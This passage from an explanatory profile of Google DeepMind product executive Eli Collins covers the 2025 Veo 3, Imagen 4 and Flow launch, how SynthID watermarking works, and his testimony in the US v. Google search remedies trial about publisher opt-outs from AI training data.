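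Van den Oord and Roman (2024) introduced the next version that December in *State-of-the-art video and image generation with Veo 2 and Imagen 3*, but Collins was the sole author of the 20 May 2025 post that presented Veo 3, Imagen 4 and Flow and announced wider access to the music model Lyria 2.

In *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools*, Collins (2025) wrote that Veo 3 was Google's first video model to generate sound along with the picture, including traffic, birdsong and dialogue between characters. Imagen 4 produced images at up to 2K resolution and spelled words in them more accurately. Lyria 2 became available to creators through YouTube Shorts and to businesses through Google's cloud service.

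Flow, a filmmaking tool, combined Veo, Imagen and Gemini. Users could describe each shot in ordinary language and keep the film's characters, locations, objects and styles in one place for reuse. In generated video, two separate requests for a clip of "an old fisherman" may produce two different men. Flow included new controls for Veo 2 that let the user supply a picture of the fisherman and ask for him in both shots.

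Collins wrote that work with filmmakers and other creators had informed these controls, which also let users specify camera movements. This is the clearest public example of user feedback shaping a product in his area, although he did not say who had asked for which controls. He also wrote that partnerships with the creative industries helped Google develop the models "responsibly", but he did not discuss in the post whether artists had agreed to the use of their work in training.

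### SynthID

Collins described SynthID in more detail than any other safeguard. It is Google DeepMind's method of watermarking AI-generated media so that software can recognise it later. People cannot see or hear the watermarks. In images and video, SynthID changes the picture itself, and Google Cloud states that it watermarks every frame Veo produces. A clip cut from a longer video should therefore still carry the watermark.

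Text has no pixels to alter, so SynthID adjusts the probabilities of the tokens a model chooses from, according to Google DeepMind. In the earlier sentence about houseplants, the model gives "snake" 50%, "spider" 30% and "ZZ" 20%. In a simplified version of the method, if a secret key favours "spider" at this point, the software raises its probability to 40% and lowers the others to about 43% and 17%. Any of the three words still reads naturally.

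The key favours different words at each point in the text. Suppose half the words in ordinary writing happen to be favoured, and the adjustment raises this to 60%. A marked text of 1,000 words would contain about 600 favoured words, while an unmarked one would contain about 500 and very rarely more than 550. Software that has the key can detect that difference easily. A marked 20-word message would have about 12 favoured words instead of 10, but roughly a quarter of unmarked messages would have at least 12 by chance. SynthID's actual scoring is more elaborate, but short texts are hard to identify for the same reason. Rewritten texts are also hard to identify, because each replaced word removes some of the evidence.

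Google DeepMind calls the marks tamper-resistant, which is a weaker claim than tamper-proof. Even a perfect watermark would show only that a picture came from a generator that uses SynthID. A picture of a flooded street without the mark may be a photograph or the output of a generator that does not use SynthID. The mark also does not show whether a picture is deceptive, since honest illustrations and hoaxes can both carry it.

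Collins wrote that by May 2025 SynthID had marked more than 10 billion images, videos, audio files and texts. He presented the watermarking as a way to reduce "misinformation and misattribution", but a watermark prevents deception only when somebody checks for it, and he did not say how often people did. In the same post he announced SynthID Detector, a website where people could upload a file and learn whether all or part of it carried the mark. Detecting a partial mark is useful when someone has used AI to add a person to a real photograph.

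Google has since moved the check from a separate website into products people already use. It added video verification to the Gemini app in December 2025, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in December*. By May 2026, its newer video model, Gemini Omni, also used SynthID, and people could verify content through the Gemini app, Chrome and Search, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026).

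## Testimony on AI training data, and his position since (May 2025 to December 2026)

On 2 May 2025, less than three weeks before he announced Veo 3, Collins testified in a federal court in Washington. The US government wanted the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and share search data with competitors. Lawyers on both sides questioned him about how Google trains and uses its AI models.

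### Why a DeepMind executive testified about search

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search by paying browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make it their default search engine. A three-week trial on remedies followed in 2025. Mehta wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that no witness at the earlier trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but that the first witness in 2025 put it "front and center".

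The plaintiffs feared that Google would extend its dominance from search into AI. They argued that Google's web index and its records of queries and clicks gave Gemini an advantage that rivals could not match. Google answered that AI was already highly competitive and that further restrictions would unfairly hold it back. It offered to give up exclusive distribution contracts for three years, including those for the Gemini app. The plaintiffs asked for much broader measures lasting up to ten years.

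Google called Collins to the stand, but the plaintiffs also used a deposition he had given as Google's representative. Under the federal rule for such depositions, a company chooses someone to answer on its behalf, and not only from their own recollection.

Google's lawyer wanted to show that rivals could compete without a search engine of their own. A language model's training data doesn't cover events after a certain date, so developers use "grounding", which Collins defined as "anchoring the output of a model on factual information" or an external database. He testified that a chatbot asked for sports scores will probably answer correctly because its developer has a deal with a company that supplies them, and that it wouldn't need a web index. He also mentioned Meta's Llama models, which had recently passed a billion downloads.

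Sports scores are a favourable example for Google because many people want them and a few companies sell them, but no company sells a feed of everything people might ask. According to Department of Justice slides, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, estimated that a bit more than half of what ChatGPT's users want depends on uncommon queries. Google declined OpenAI's request to use its search results for grounding, although it agreed to supply Meta.

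In his deposition, Collins said that AICore, the Android software that runs AI models on a phone, supported only Google's Gemini Nano. The plaintiffs presented this as Google favouring itself. Mehta found that other developers could still work with phone makers to use the same chips, and that Samsung's phones already carried a Samsung model alongside Nano. He refused to ban self-preferencing.

### What the publisher opt-out covers

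Since 2023 Google has let publishers opt their sites' content out of training for its AI models, through a control called Google-Extended. Collins testified that if a publisher opts out, Google DeepMind cannot use the content for any form of training. But the control does not apply to Google's search organisation, which adapts Gemini models for its own products. One of these is AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google introduced at the top of search results in 2024.

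Diana Aguilar, a Justice Department lawyer, asked whether the search organisation could train Gemini on data that publishers had opted out of training. "Correct — for use in search," Collins replied, according to Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*.

This is possible because training happens in stages. Collins explained that pretraining occurs once and produces a general model, which post-training then modifies. Google DeepMind pretrains Gemini without the opted-out articles and gives the model to the search organisation, which can then continue the pretraining, or fine-tune the model, on text that includes them. Whether the opt-out applies therefore depends on which part of Google does the training, though a publisher could easily have assumed that it covered the whole company.

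Google knew that the distinction was awkward. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) quotes an internal Google document about how much control to give publishers over the feature that became AI Overviews. In April 2024 Google chose to keep the existing arrangement, which its staff summarised as "do what we say, say what we do, but carefully". In the document, staff advised against telling publishers that a control opted them out of training, because Google did not want to explain the difference between training Gemini and training the search feature. The plaintiffs selected these quotations, but the wording is Google's and is hard to read as anything but deliberately vague.

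### One article, four choices

If a local newspaper publishes an investigation into its city's water supply and leaves Google's controls at their default settings, Google can list the article in search results, use it to pretrain Gemini and train search models, and summarise it in an AI Overview.

If the newspaper opts out through Google-Extended, Google DeepMind cannot train on the article, and Google cannot use it to ground answers in the Gemini app or in Vertex AI, its product for business customers. The article stays in search results. Collins testified that the Gemini app often links to the pages that Search returns, so the newspaper may lose some visitors from the app. Google's search organisation can still train on the article, and an AI Overview can still summarise the reporters' findings.

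To stay out of AI Overviews, the newspaper can add a "no-snippet" tag, which bars Google from showing extracts from the page. But the tag also removes the text under the ordinary search link, so a resident searching for news about the water would see only a headline, while competing results each show a sentence or two. The tag does not stop Google's search organisation from training on the article. The plaintiffs said a publisher could prevent that only by giving up all its search traffic.

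The newspaper would do that by blocking Google's crawler, the program that copies web pages for the index. Blocking keeps the article out of Gemini's training, search models and AI Overviews, but also out of Google's search results. Turley called this "economically prohibitive" for most publishers, because they get most of their traffic from Google. Mehta agreed that it was not tenable, although he did not discuss the no-snippet tag when describing the publishers' options.

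None of these controls removes an article from a model that Google has already trained, so a newspaper that opts out can affect only later models.

### The 160 billion tokens

Aguilar asked Collins how much more data the search organisation had than Google DeepMind had used for training. He did not know. She then produced a Google document dated 26 August 2024 and titled "Search GenAI <> Gemini v3". According to Bloomberg, it showed that Google had started with 160 billion tokens and removed 80 billion because publishers had opted out. When Mehta asked whether opt-outs had therefore removed 50 per cent, Collins replied, "That is correct."

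Bloomberg did not name the dataset. The document's title and Aguilar's question suggest it was material that the search organisation could contribute to a version of Gemini, but they do not confirm this. In *Publisher Opt-Outs Affected Half of Google's A.I. Training*, the blog Pixel Envy took the figure to mean half of all the data Google uses to train its AI models. That reading is very unlikely to be correct, because Google had trained even the older LaMDA on 1.56 trillion words, roughly ten times as much text.

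Pixel Envy also concluded that at least half of publishers object to Google's use of their work, but the figure measures the share of text, not the share of publishers. If five publishers out of a hundred own half the text and only those five opt out, half the text is removed even though the other 95 publishers have not opted out.

Going by this figure, the gap in the opt-out could let the search organisation, if it used this dataset without the filter, train on twice as much of the data as Google DeepMind could.

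### Search data in Gemini

The same document listed two other kinds of data that could improve Google's models: YouTube videos and search "sessions data", which record what people do while using Search. Aguilar also showed Collins a briefing document with a comment from Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, who wondered how much better a model trained on search data, including rankings, would be than one trained without that data. Aguilar asked whether Google had built such a model. "Not that I'm aware," Collins said, though he agreed that Hassabis had thought it would be interesting.

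This seems to conflict with other testimony he gave. The U.S. Department of Justice cites his testimony that Gemini's pretraining included "Search augmented QA", a set of questions and answers prepared from a Google dataset called Aquarium. The plaintiffs call this "user-side data", meaning records of what people search for and click on, but elsewhere in the same filing they describe Aquarium as questions and answers derived from web pages in Google's index. A pair such as "When did the bridge open?" and "1932" could come from a web page without revealing anything about anyone's searches.

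Collins's two answers are compatible if Gemini learned from material that the search organisation had prepared, but nobody ran the comparison Hassabis had in mind. The plaintiffs had some evidence that Google planned to go further. Their expert Greg Durrett cited an internal document according to which Google had approved using search signals in pretraining to give authoritative pages more weight and spam less. The approval does not prove that Google used the signals, and Collins said only that he was not aware of a model built with search data.

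### The ruling and the publishers' objection

Mehta issued his decision on 2 September 2025. He cited Collins mostly on basic matters, such as what pretraining and grounding are, and on Collins's statement that Google had no significant product without generative AI. Mehta relied chiefly on Elizabeth Reid, the vice president in charge of Google Search, for the limits of the opt-out, which she had confirmed in her own testimony.

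Mehta banned exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors. He set a six-year term for the remedies and did not require Google to sell Chrome.

The plaintiffs had also asked Mehta to make Google offer publishers a separate opt-out for each product. The newspaper in the example could then have stayed in search results while keeping its investigation out of AI Overviews and search-model training. Mehta accepted that publishers were "caught between a rock and a hard place" but refused the request. He wrote that no publisher had testified and that the illegal contracts were with the companies that distribute Google's search engine, not with websites. He did not rule on whether Google's use of publishers' work was lawful, because the case did not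 raise that question.

The News/Media Alliance, a trade body that represents more than 2,000 publishers, said it was disappointed. Its president, Danielle Coffey, said Google was forcing publishers to give away their content for AI in order to remain in Search, and called this "a no-win scenario". Digiday reported that the alliance was exploring its next steps, though Coffey would not say what they were.

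Google's evidence at the trial included an internal document stating that a page linked in an AI Overview gets more clicks than it would as an ordinary search result. This could be true even if publishers as a group lose readers. For example, if 100 people search for the city's water problems, 50 might click on a result, including 10 who choose the newspaper's. With an AI Overview, the newspaper might get 12 clicks while the total falls to 30, because more people find what they need in the overview. Mehta found some evidence that features like AI Overviews reduce clicks on ordinary results, and wrote that publishers were losing traffic and revenue.

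Google's expert Lorin Hitt testified that publishers were making content deals with both Google and its competitors. "Everybody's working with everybody else," he said. His testimony helped Google defeat another proposal, a ban on exclusive deals with publishers, but it does little to help local newspapers that have no content deals.

Mehta later wrote another *Memorandum Opinion* on how to draft the final judgment, and remarked that the saying "the devil is in the details" suited the task.

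### His position since

The witness list at the end of the September 2025 ruling gives Collins's title as Vice President of Product, Google DeepMind. This is the last dated confirmation of his post. It is stronger evidence that he held the post in May, when he testified, than in September, because courts usually identify witnesses by their jobs at the time of testimony. Whether he still held the post in December 2026 is not established.

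The management above Collins changed twice. In June 2025 Pichai gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, the additional role of Google's chief AI architect. Kavukcuoglu was to lead AI-powered product development across the company and report directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). The new role overlapped with Collins's area, but Reuters did not report how it would affect Google DeepMind's product staff.

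On 5 August 2026 Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day management to become the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu became responsible for Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers. Jeff Dean, one of Gemini's technical leads, left to start a company with another veteran Google engineer, Sanjay Ghemawat.

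Pichai did not appoint a new chief executive for the unit. In Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), employees said the changes shifted power back to Google's headquarters in Mountain View.

Pichai and Hassabis did not mention Collins, but they named only a handful of people, so this is no evidence that he had left. Google DeepMind had other product vice presidents in 2026, such as Tulsee Doshi, but this is no evidence of his departure either, since a unit of its size can have several.
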